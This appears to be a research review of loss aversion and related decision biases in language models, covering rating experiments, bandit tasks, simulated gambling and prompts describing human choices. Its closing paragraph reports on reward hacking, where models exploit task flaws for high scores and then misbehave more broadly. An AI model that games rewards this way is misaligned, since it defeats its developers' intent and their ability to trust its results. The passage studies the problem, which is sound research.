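Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing each amount, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They use the ratings to study how models connect outcomes with words for feelings, not as evidence that models feel anything. A model that had picked up the common saying that losses hurt more than gains please might rate a loss further from zero than a gain of the same size.

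When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at an average of about +50, the top of the scale, but losses of the same size at only about −26. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly for amounts below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. Marks and Vollberg call the general pattern "silicon gain amplification".

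The ratings also rose slowly with the amount. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices. At an exponent of 0.2, winning £10 rates only about 1.6 times as high as winning £1. The scale stopped at 50, which could cause some of this flattening, and Marks and Vollberg did not try a longer one. But the limit would not explain why gains scored higher than losses, because the scale had equal room on both sides.

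Both patterns weakened when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 could compare amounts. With all the amounts in one list, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. Part of the change arose because GPT-5 nano repeated the amount as its rating in 25 of its 30 runs, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. When the models rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the curves straightened only partly, and the preference for gains disappeared in Kimi K2.5 but only weakened in GPT-5 nano.

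A second experiment used rises and falls in share prices instead of coin flips. The same two models again rated gains more strongly when shown one price change at a time. The difference was no longer significant when they were also shown other changes or their own earlier ratings.

### Where the preference for gains might come from

The asymmetry may come from post-training. People tend to prefer agreeable, positive answers, so a model trained on their preferences might describe good outcomes in stronger terms than bad ones. To check this, Marks and Vollberg looked at ratings from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with no post-training. It showed the asymmetry too, rating winning £5 at about +41 and losing £5 at about −32.

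That result suggests that pretraining contributes, but it is preliminary. It comes from a single base model, which Marks and Vollberg tested in February 2026 with different wording that did not state the 50% chance. The provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test with the corrected prompts. The fitted weight on gains was larger than the weight on losses in 62% of the base model's 60 runs, which is less consistent than in most of the post-trained models.

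Marks and Vollberg suggest that human language may be the source of the bias, because positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages. They did not measure the emotional content of any model's training text, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, training on human text produced a bias that people do not have. A model could learn the slant in how people write about gains and losses without learning how people choose between them.

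In the human experiment that Marks and Vollberg adapted, people rated gains and losses about equally but showed loss aversion when they had to choose. The language models favoured gains when rating gains and losses separately, but this asymmetry largely vanished in their choices. Ratings and choices may still rely on the same values, because every choice involves a comparison, and comparison also weakened the asymmetry in the ratings.

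Marks and Vollberg tested the connection more directly by trying to predict each model's choices from its own ratings. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings never predicted choices better than the monetary amounts did. For Kimi K2.5, the ratings did better in the coin-flip experiment when the model could see its earlier answers, but only against a single prospect theory curve for all 30 runs. Separate curves for each run predicted the choices better than the ratings did. There is therefore no solid evidence that the reported feelings guided the choices.

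### Preferences and beliefs

Models might share human biases other than loss aversion. Bini and colleagues put sixteen classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as informative as a large one. They counted an answer as rational if it followed standard economic theory and as human-like if it matched the most common human mistake.

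The table shows how often, in percent, the largest of the newer models gave human-like answers to the preference questions. The first row covers the pair of problems in which the chooser has already received 1,000 or 2,000. "Narrow framing" means judging a gamble in isolation from others that affect the same total. "Ambiguity aversion" means preferring known odds to unknown ones.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
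|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss versions of the same choice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow framing | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

GPT-4 always changed its choice when the problem described the same outcomes as losses, but it never gave the loss-averse answer to the question about loss aversion. A framing effect in a language model therefore can't be used to infer its λ. The most consistent bias was ambiguity aversion, which all four models showed every time. Tak and colleagues also found ambiguity aversion close to the maximum in most of their models, and stronger than is typical of people.

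Newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On belief questions, by contrast, newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

The evidence that model size affects answers is weaker for preferences than for beliefs. Across the four model families, larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers to preference questions. They also gave more human-like answers, but that increase was not statistically significant. On belief questions, both newer and larger models were significantly more rational and less human-like.

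Two financial tasks gave similar results. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of past values and asked for forecasts. The smaller models expected unusual values to persist for too long, as people do. The larger models judged persistence well when forecasting one step ahead, but made the same mistake at five steps. When asked to invest in shares after seeing a price chart, the larger models relied more than the smaller ones on visually striking price movements, which also influence people's investments.

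Bini and colleagues conjecture that the preference results arise because larger and newer models rely more on RLHF, but they did not test this. They suggest that belief answers improved because more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer. The models they tested are now old. If human-like preferences had kept strengthening with each generation, one might expect clear loss aversion in newer models. Marks and Vollberg's estimates of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not fit that expectation. However, Bini and colleagues measured loss aversion with one question, while Marks and Vollberg varied the amounts across many gambles, so the difference could come from the tests as well as the models.

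### Noise and ties

When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies both options and cannot change which one is better. It can still change how consistently a fitted model picks the better option, and this makes it impossible to separate from noise. Researchers usually assume that the chance of picking an option depends on its advantage in value multiplied by a consistency factor, μ. Take a choice between losing £4 for certain and an even chance of losing £10 or nothing. With no curvature, the sure loss is worth −4λ and the gamble −5λ, so the sure loss is better by λ. The chance of choosing it is then

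σ(μ × λ)

This comes to 88% whether λ is 2 and μ is 1 or λ is 1 and μ is 2, so no number of such choices could show which description is right.

The problem also affects fits that combine different kinds of gamble. If the same μ is used for gains and losses, a model that makes fewer errors about losses can appear to weigh them more heavily. This may be why Kimi K2.5's λ is 1.05 in the mixed gambles and 1.07 across all the choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore warn against interpreting λ from loss-only gambles.

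Too little noise also causes problems. In part of the share-price experiment, both models bought whenever the possible gain exceeded the possible loss and declined whenever the two were equal. The closest unequal amounts were 9% and 10%, so with straight value curves, any λ above 1 and below about 1.11 predicts the same choices. The fitting procedure nevertheless returned a λ of 1.106 with a narrow margin of error. Marks and Vollberg exclude these estimates because the values reflect how the models handled ties and which amounts were on the list.

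Declining gambles that have the same expected value as the sure option looks like mild loss aversion, but it doesn't lower the expected value. In the coin-flip experiment, all the models except GPT-4o mini took such gambles only 11% to 38% of the time. Some of these gambles had no possible loss, so at least some of the reluctance may be risk aversion or a default to the safer answer. Marks and Vollberg's formula has no separate term for a general reluctance to gamble, unlike the β₀ that Tak and colleagues used, so any such reluctance has to show up in the other parameters, including λ. Most of their λ estimates are slightly above 1, but the excess may therefore not be loss aversion at all. Tversky and Kahneman's check, which adds the same sum to every outcome so that nothing is a loss, would help separate these explanations.

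### Familiar questions and assumed roles

A model may also recognise a famous question and could then reproduce the well-known human answer, or the answer that textbooks call correct, without weighing the options. Bini and colleagues used a pair of problems that keeps much of the wording of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which other texts have quoted and explained for decades. Ross and colleagues reworded their questions and tested whether models could follow the task, but could not rule out that the answers came from memory of the original studies. Gambles with many different amounts, like those of Marks and Vollberg, are harder to answer from memory, although a model could still recognise the type of experiment.

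In one attempt to remove biases, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of prospect theory's main findings and told them, as rational investors, to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with telling them only to be rational investors, this reduced rational answers to three prospect theory questions by about 29% and increased human-like answers by about 20%. Bini and colleagues attribute this to too much information, but the summary may instead have led the models to reproduce the human pattern despite the instruction.

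A model's answers also depend on the role it is asked to play. Asking models to think as rational investors raised rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3%, while asking them to think as ordinary retail investors lowered them by 3.9%. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed a different attitude to losses when playing people of different ages than when advising people of those ages. An estimate of λ therefore describes a model in a particular role, answering questions about money it cannot win or lose.

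## Language models that learn from wins and losses

Most of the gambles put to language models stated the odds, and the models were not shown what their choices had earned. In other experiments, a model chooses repeatedly and sees the results. Its parameters do not change during the task, so it learns only by using the record of earlier results in its prompt. Researchers have found several human-like biases in these tasks, including judging a payout relative to the one offered alongside it and continuing to bet after losses. These biases are distinct from loss aversion, and some of the behaviour is the opposite of what loss aversion would produce.

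### Judging a payout by its neighbour

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave chat models a bandit task with eight slot machines. In the first phase, the machines always appeared in the same pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose from each pair five times and saw what both machines paid. It then chose once from each of the 28 possible pairings, without seeing any further results.

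In the first phase, a model only has to learn which machine in each pair is better. Later, the $18 machine appears beside the $21 machine. The $18 machine usually paid more than its first neighbour, while the $21 machine usually paid less than its own, so a model that has learned "better than its neighbour" instead of "worth about 18" will wrongly choose the $18 machine.

GPT-4 Turbo made this mistake. By the end of the first phase, it chose the better machine in a familiar pair nearly 99% of the time. But it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only 17% of runs, even though the prompt listed every earlier payout. When the difference was larger, it chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in 90% of runs. Llama-2-70B was close to chance when the machines were $3 apart, and two weaker models learned too little for Hayes and colleagues to analyse further.

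People might prefer the $18 machine out of habit, having chosen it often, but habit cannot explain the models' choices because the prompts did not include the models' earlier choices. Changes to the prompt had large effects. The table shows how often each model chose the $21 machine over the $18 one.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain record of payouts | 17% | 50% |
| Model first rates its feelings about each machine | 30% | 60% |
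| Model first estimates what each machine pays | 97% | 80% |
| Each payout on a separate line, without round numbers | 87% | 50% |
| Record states how much more or less each machine paid than its neighbour | 3% | 13% |

When the prompt spelled out the differences, Llama-2-70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. Asking for an estimate first almost eliminated the bias in both models, so they could use the payouts correctly when the prompt led them to.

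A larger study by Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, covered five bandit tasks and four chat models, with 30 runs for each combination of task, model and prompt. Spelling out the differences raised accuracy in the original pairings from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it on the later test from 77.1% to 73.4%. The bias was significant in two of the five tasks when the prompt gave a plain record, and in four when it spelled out the differences.

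Hayes and colleagues described the models' choices with a formula that mixes two ways of valuing a payout:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value runs from 0 for the lowest payout seen so far to 1 for the highest. With two machines, the relative value is 1 for the better payout in a round and 0 for the worse. If payouts range from $15 to $36, $18 has an absolute value of about 0.14 and $21 about 0.29. Suppose $18 was the better payout in its round and $21 was the worse in a different round. If the weight on relative value, ω, is 0.2, the $18 machine is worth about 0.31 and the $21 machine about 0.23, so the model ranks the lower-paying machine higher. For these payouts, any ω above 0.125 produces the same error. Averaged over tasks and models, the fitted ω was 0.13 with the plain record and 0.26 with the differences spelled out.

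This formula uses the neighbour's payout as a reference point but gives no extra weight to falling short of it, so the bias is not loss aversion. Only one of the five tasks included actual losses, and in that task the bias was significant only when the prompt spelled out the differences.

### Whether the bias comes from the model or the prompt

To see whether post-training was necessary, Hayes and colleagues gave the eight-machine task to the base model Gemma-7B. In 16 of the 28 later pairings, a machine that had been the better of its pair faced one that had been the worse of its pair. The previously better machine actually pays more in 10 of those 16, so a perfect chooser would pick it 62.5% of the time. Gemma picked it 61% of the time when given the plain record and 91% of the time when the differences were spelled out.

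Hayes and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that pretraining alone can produce the bias. But Gemma, the base model, showed the bias only when the text repeatedly described one machine as paying more than the other. With the plain record, Gemma showed little sign of having learned which machines were better, so that result can't establish whether it has the bias. The chat models did show the bias with a plain record in some tasks, so the prompt is not the only cause. Results from one base model are not enough to determine how much post-training adds to the bias.

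The prompt also changed Gemma's internal activity. With the plain record, 19% of the units in its last layer tracked differences in absolute value and 3% tracked differences in relative value. When the prompt spelled out the differences, 2% tracked differences in absolute value and 72% tracked differences in relative value. These are correlations, and Hayes and colleagues did not test whether altering the units would change Gemma's choices.

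The chat models also tended to prefer machines that won most rounds, even when their average payout was lower. In one task, they chose between a machine that paid $27 four times in five and $12 otherwise, and one that always paid $26. The first machine won most rounds but averaged only $24. Preferring it means giving too little weight to the rare bad result, a bias that later work examined directly.

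### Following the last result

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people make 100 choices between the same two options. The researchers did not state the odds, but they showed the outcomes of both options after each choice. The models received the history of earlier rounds either as a running chat or as a full summary in each prompt. The table gives the range across both models and both formats.

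| Option A | Option B | Better on average | Models choosing B | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 74–90% | 71% |
| Always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | B | 14–49% | 28% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, winning in the same rounds as A | B | 59–96% | 91% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, winning when A does not | B | 50–61% | 65% |

In the first two tasks, models and people both chose as if they gave the rare result too little weight, whereas people who read the odds tend to give rare results too much. The first task counts against loss aversion as the explanation, although the second task alone might look like loss aversion because most choosers avoided frequent small losses. With undistorted probabilities and a straight value curve, option B in the first task is worth 0.9 − λ, so anyone with a λ of 0.9 or more should refuse it, but most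 of the models and people chose it.

The models often reached these averages differently from people. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the rule of picking whichever option had paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% for people. Always following that rule would lead to choosing B about 90% of the time in the first task and 10% in the second, because B pays more in about those shares of rounds. In the fourth task, where each option is equally likely to pay more in a given round, following the rule means choosing B only half the time, even though B pays 4.5 on average and A pays 3.

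The difference was clearest after a rare result. When option B produced a loss of 10, the models avoided it in the next round, then mostly returned to it one round later. People were least influenced by the loss three rounds after it happened, then became more cautious again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the results. A surprise also made people more likely to switch in either direction. Among those who had just chosen the safe option, 58% switched to B after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1, a pattern none of the models showed.

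A full summary in the prompt helped Gemini choose the better option 96% of the time in the third task, but it did not reliably help elsewhere. Both models could have calculated the averages from the summary, but as in the slot-machine experiments, they did not always use the information well.

### Loss aversion across GPT versions

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, estimated λ in a task that showed models the result of every choice. They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who gave models lottery pairs. Four OpenAI models each completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. The comparison group was 747 people from an earlier study.

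Estimated loss aversion was high in GPT-3.5, similar to that of people in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and below the neutral value of 1 in GPT-4.1. Estimated risk aversion did not differ significantly between versions, but GPT-4.1 gambled more than the earlier models and about as often as people. In the fits, part of this pattern comes from tendencies to accept or avoid gambles regardless of their value.

The decline does not support the idea that successive models become more loss averse. But comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of post-training. Wang and colleagues also fitted one consistency factor to all the gambles, so changes in noise may account for part of the decline.

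The formula also treats each choice as independent of the results before it. The models' happiness ratings depended on earlier results, more so in the newer versions, but the analysis does not show whether losing made a model gamble differently next time.

### Betting again after a loss

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*) tested whether six small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025 chase losses, as people with gambling problems often do. They use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, and do not claim that models have cravings. Each model started with $100 and could bet on a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average.

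When every bet had to be $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could choose how much to bet, between 5.4% and 72.3% did. Llama 3.1 8B's bankruptcy rate rose the most, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Loss aversion would discourage this behaviour. If probabilities are undistorted and the value function has no curvature, a $1 bet is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7λ, which is negative for any λ above about 0.86. A loss-averse chooser who knew the odds would therefore stop at once. Prospect theory can still explain why someone already losing keeps gambling. If they measure results from the original $100, the curvature of the value function makes a chance of getting back to $100 attractive.

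Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by how much the share of the balance staked rose after a loss. This share can rise even if the stake stays the same. For example, someone who loses a $10 bet from $100 and bets $10 again has gone from staking 10% to 11.1%. When the bet size was fixed, the share rose by 10% on average after a single loss. When the models chose the bet size, it rose by 58%, so the smaller balance alone cannot explain the increase.

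The 58% still overstates how systematically the models raised their bets, because the measure counts every decrease in the share as zero. A model that randomly doubled or halved the share after each loss would score 50%. The share also rose by 28% after a single win, so the models did not raise their bets only to recover losses.

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B separately tested the choices that free betting allowed. Depending on the condition, the model had to bet $70 each time, chose a stake once and kept it, or chose a new stake every round, with a maximum of either $70 or $100.

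| Betting rule | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Chosen every round, up to $100 | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

Bankruptcy was most common where the average stake was smallest. Choosing a new stake made Llama much more likely to keep playing, and playing a losing machine for a long time tends to use up the money. This is loss chasing in the sense of continuing to bet after losing, rather than making ever larger bets.

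Low participation under fixed betting does not explain the whole difference. With a limit of $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash placed a bet in every game under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet the limit and in 62% when it could bet less. Comparing games after the same total amount of betting narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Odds, examples and self-set goals

Some prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning, so a model could calculate that playing the machine lost money on average. Lee and colleagues found bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower with this information than without it, when comparing prompts with the same number of added instructions. Telling models directly that playing lost money on average and that stopping was best had a larger effect. With free bets, it reduced the bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% in Llama, from 32% to 2%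 in Gemini and from 15% to zero in Gemma 2 9B.

Lee and colleagues also put an example game in the prompt to see whether models would copy a player who raised the stakes. Of the four models available through their developers' services, they tested three, each with fixed and free bets. Only Gemini with free bets went bankrupt significantly more often after the escalating example than after a cautious one (52% compared with 21%). That result is uncertain because an error in the example made escalation look more profitable. The test covered only copying from the prompt, so the models could still have learned to chase losses from stories about gamblers in their training text.

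In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward had almost no effect. The target may have acted as a reference point. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had $66 left and reasoned that it needed to gain at least $34 to reach $100. But models also raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated outright.

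The written reasoning gives weaker evidence of loss chasing. Under free betting, a keyword search found more language about recovering losses in five of the six models. But the search looked for words such as "recover", so it would also count GPT-4.1 mini's warning that raising bets to recover losses could use up its funds.

In the two open models, Lee and colleagues found internal patterns that predicted how aggressively a model would bet, but adding these patterns did not change the bets. They then built another pattern from the difference between rounds with unusually high and unusually low bets. Adding it raised bets in both models, and removing it lowered them. The experiment shows that something in the network controls bet size, but not that the network represents losses as worse than gains.

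### Images, news and "memories"

Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, studied whether unrelated good and bad associations affect investment choices. Eight GPT models repeatedly chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock won 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model had to infer which it faced over six rounds. If k of n payouts have been positive, the probability that the stock is good is

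1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

One positive payout raises the probability that the stock is good from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. The stock is worth $5 on average if it is good and −$5 if it is bad, so it beats the bond only when that probability is above 80%. A model that maximised expected value would buy the stock after two positive payouts, but not after one.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the models an image, asked what memories it brought to mind, and told them that the image had nothing to do with the investment. The models were 17.7% more likely to choose the stock after the most positive images than after the most negative ones. The images did not substantially change the models' estimates of whether the stock was good, so they seem to have affected the models' willingness to take risks rather than their beliefs about the stock.

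Zheng also trained versions of GPT-4o mini on fictional news or restaurant reviews. The version trained on good financial news chose the stock 65% of the time, compared with 49% for the version trained on bad news. The versions trained on positive and negative restaurant reviews chose it 49% and 36% of the time, respectively. These "memories" were images and added training text, not the model's own record of gains and losses. The results show that mood or tone can affect risk taking, but they do not measure how a model responds to losing.

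The models in Zheng's study overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. Zheng describes this as consistent with loss aversion, but it is a distortion of beliefs about probability and would be the same if the models weighed gains and losses equally. Zheng also argues that the influence of memory is a lasting feature of such systems, but reasoning models, and models told to work through the problem step by step, made almost rational choices. Similarly, Hayes and colleagues found that estimating payouts first nearly removed relative value bias.

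### A reported λ of 1.87

On a platform where language models bet real money, agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model predicted whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall over the next minute. The platform's operator analysed about 12,000 of their written reasoning traces and reported that the reasoning changed about 1.87 times as much after a loss as after a win, a ratio it called a "loss aversion coefficient".

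This figure compares changes in text, and depends on which features the operator counted and how much weight each received. It is not λ in the usual sense, because it does not measure how large a possible gain an agent would need before risking a given loss. Its closeness to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 therefore means little.

An agent may also have good reason to change its reasoning more after a loss, because the loss suggests that its prediction method failed. Suppose an agent thinks each bet has a 65% chance of winning. A win exceeds its expectation by 0.35 and a loss falls short by 0.65, which is 1.86 times as much. If its reasoning changed in proportion to its surprise, the operator's measure would be almost exactly as reported, even if the agent gave losses no extra weight. The operator did find that surprising results changed the agents' confidence more.

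The agents chose their own stakes and the market decided the results, so wins and losses could differ in size, in the agent's confidence beforehand and in market conditions. The operator suggests that RLHF passed on a human dislike of losses, but comparing finished assistants cannot test that. A more informative experiment would assign wins and losses at random, keep stakes and stated confidence equal, and then offer the agents mixed gambles of different sizes.

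## Telling a model how people chose

If language models copy human decision biases, telling a model how people chose should change its own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this by putting descriptions of human choices into prompts for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024. Both models shifted towards the choices described, even when the prompt presented them as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research papers on a bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiments only covered prompts, however, and nobody appears to have tested whether training a model on such papers makes it loss averse.

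### Two invented currencies

The first two experiments used Tenits and Tanas, made-up currencies with a one-to-one exchange rate. In the first, the prompt included statements that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on for larger sums. The names were swapped in half the sessions. The model then chose between a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. Because the currencies are worth the same, the lottery always pays the equivalent of 10, and taking a sure 5 gives up half the money.

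Both models were more likely to take a sure amount in the currency people preferred. With a sure 10, models could copy people without giving anything up, and 37.5% of sessions followed the human preference. The share fell to 17.0% with a sure 5, which required giving something up.

In the second experiment, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, 111 over 109 and 413 over 407. Someone who valued the two currencies equally would make the same choices, because the Tenit amount is always larger. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o inferred in its written answer that people preferred it. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, since the choices do not show a preference.

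The inference that people prefer Tenits is more reasonable than the paper suggests. The prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently". Choosing 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas means that people value a Tana at no more than about 1.015 Tenits, but it doesn't limit how much more they might value a Tenit. If people treat the currencies differently, any sizeable preference must therefore be for Tenits. Human readers might conclude the same, and the experiment had no human comparison group. But the models also adopted the preference themselves, although the prompt stated that the currencies were objectively equal.

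### Copying answers about losses

The third experiment used six coin flips. Each paid $6 on tails, and the loss on heads ranged from $2 to $7. The prompt first described how people had answered the same six questions in a fictitious experiment, then asked for the model's own choices.

In the loss-averse version, 60% of people accepted the bet with a $2 loss, half accepted a $3 loss, and most refused larger losses. In the gain-seeking version, 80% accepted a $5 loss and 65% accepted a $6 loss. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 sessions for each combination of model, version and sample size, and estimated λ from the point where the model switched from accepting the bet to refusing it.

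| Chooser | λ after reading about loss-averse people | λ after reading about gain-seeking people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10,583 participants | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o, 43 participants | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Qwen, 10,583 participants | 1.74 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, 43 participants | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Someone who gives the majority's answer every time | 1.75 | 0.93 |

The last row applies the same method to a chooser who always gives the most common human answer and accepts the $3 loss, on which people split evenly. Qwen's averages are almost identical to this chooser's, so it may have copied the answers one by one without acquiring a general attitude to losses. Asking it about bets with different amounts, such as a $20 gain, would help show whether it had acquired one.

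GPT-4o moved less. With an even chance of winning $6, a chooser who maximises expected value accepts a possible loss of $5 and refuses one of $7. The method gives this chooser a λ of 1.10 if they refuse the fair bet, where the possible loss is also $6, and 0.93 if they accept it. GPT-4o's λ of 1.07 after reading about gain-seeking people is therefore close to that of someone who maximises expected value. Its higher values after reading about loss-averse people suggest that it often refused the bet with a $5 loss, giving up an average of 50 cents each time.

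The descriptions affected GPT-4o more when the loss was $5 than when the bet was fair. Yechiam and Tarabeih had expected the most copying on the fair bet, where refusing doesn't change the expected payoff. They suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly loss averse, so the loss at which it was indifferent to the bet was below $6. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o usually declined the fair bet whatever it had read, so the descriptions could make little difference there.

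The size of the human sample made almost no difference to either model's answers. If 60% of 43 people refuse a bet, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so most people in general might accept it. With 10,583 people, the margin is about 1 point. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the small effect of sample size as a sign of shallow copying. But 60% may be the best available estimate in both cases, so a model imitating a typical participant should give about the same answer.

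### Research papers in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih then replaced the fictitious results with the titles and abstracts of three real meta-analyses of human loss aversion, which reported average λ values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models answered the same coin-flip questions, with a few larger losses added.

GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper in the prompt. It rose to 1.79 after the abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 and fell to 1.04 after the one reporting 1.07. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after the second abstract as after the first. Qwen's λ stayed between 1.05 and 1.17, and the number of bets it accepted differed by 9%. When Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the full papers, without author details, references or figures, its λ was 1.52 after the first paper and 1.08 after the second, a smaller but still clear effect.

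GPT-4o may simply have applied the λ of 1.96 given in the abstract. Someone with that λ would risk $3 to win $6, because the loss would count as $5.88, but would refuse to risk $4. The method assigns this person a λ of 1.75, close to GPT-4o's 1.79.

Yechiam and Tarabeih emphasise that the models copied loss aversion even though the papers presented it as a bias. Their experiment cannot show whether calling it a bias reduced the copying, because they did not test the same findings without that label.

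Without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o showed no clear loss aversion. Its starting value of 1.09, which they interpret as slight loss aversion, is almost exactly the 1.10 that their method gives a chooser who maximises expected value and declines the fair bet.

### Copying or following instructions

In the experiment with research papers, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided. The sessions with no paper did not include this instruction, so the rise in GPT-4o's λ from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effects of the abstract and the instruction.

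Comparing one abstract with another avoids that problem, because the instruction was the same for both. It still doesn't show that the model came to share the bias. A model that followed the instruction had little information besides the abstract, so it may have chosen as the people described there would.

Models readily adopt attitudes assigned in a prompt. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma estimated λ at 1.12 to 1.90 in four models, including GPT-4o. Assigning the models behavioural profiles moved their choices closer to typical human patterns. A model that acts as a loss-averse investor on request is playing a role, and the abstracts may have worked similarly.

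Obedience is less likely to explain all of the copying. In the experiment with 43 or 10,583 participants, the model was not told to rely only on the text, although seeing the human answers just before the same questions may have hinted that it should follow them. Bini and colleagues provide stronger evidence in finding that a summary of prospect theory made models' answers more human-like, even though the models were told to avoid the mistakes it described. A clearer test of the abstracts would present one as unrelated background and ask the model to make as much money as possible.

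### When copying weakens

In a follow-up, Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer all six coin flips together instead of one at a time. The descriptions of human choices then affected only its answer to the fair bet, where accepting and refusing have the same expected value. They borrowed this method from research on reducing human biases, in which people consider several similar decisions together. The result suggests that a small change to the prompt can prevent the model from copying human choices when doing so costs money.

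However, showing bets together does not always make a model less loss averse. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, which did not describe any human choices, Kimi K2.5's estimated λ was higher when it saw all the gambles in a list.

Newer models may also copy people less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models had become more risk neutral over time when choosing in realistic scenarios. It suggests that they have become better at applying the simple rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value. A model that relies on this rule should be harder to influence when copying people would cost it money. But Yechiam and Tarabeih's results come from two older models, and testing this would require giving newer models the same descriptions of human choices.

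### From prompts to training

When a paper is in the prompt, the model can use its text directly. A paper in the training data is one of an enormous number of documents, and it affects the model's answers only through the small changes that training on it made to the model's parameters.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared putting information in a model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the model received facts about fictional celebrities, each written as a name followed by a description, and then had to name the celebrity from the description. It was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The difference was smaller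 when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

Prompting does not always have an advantage over fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages and found that the two methods generalised equally well to unfamiliar cases. But those tests concern facts and grammatical rules, while the question here is whether a description of behaviour changes what a model does.

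*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing what the developer intended. Models rewarded for this in training can start to misbehave more generally. Earlier work reduced this problem with prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable, for instance because it helps developers find the flaws. Training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents with a similar message did not provide the same protection. An idea can therefore have an effect in a prompt that it lacks in training data.

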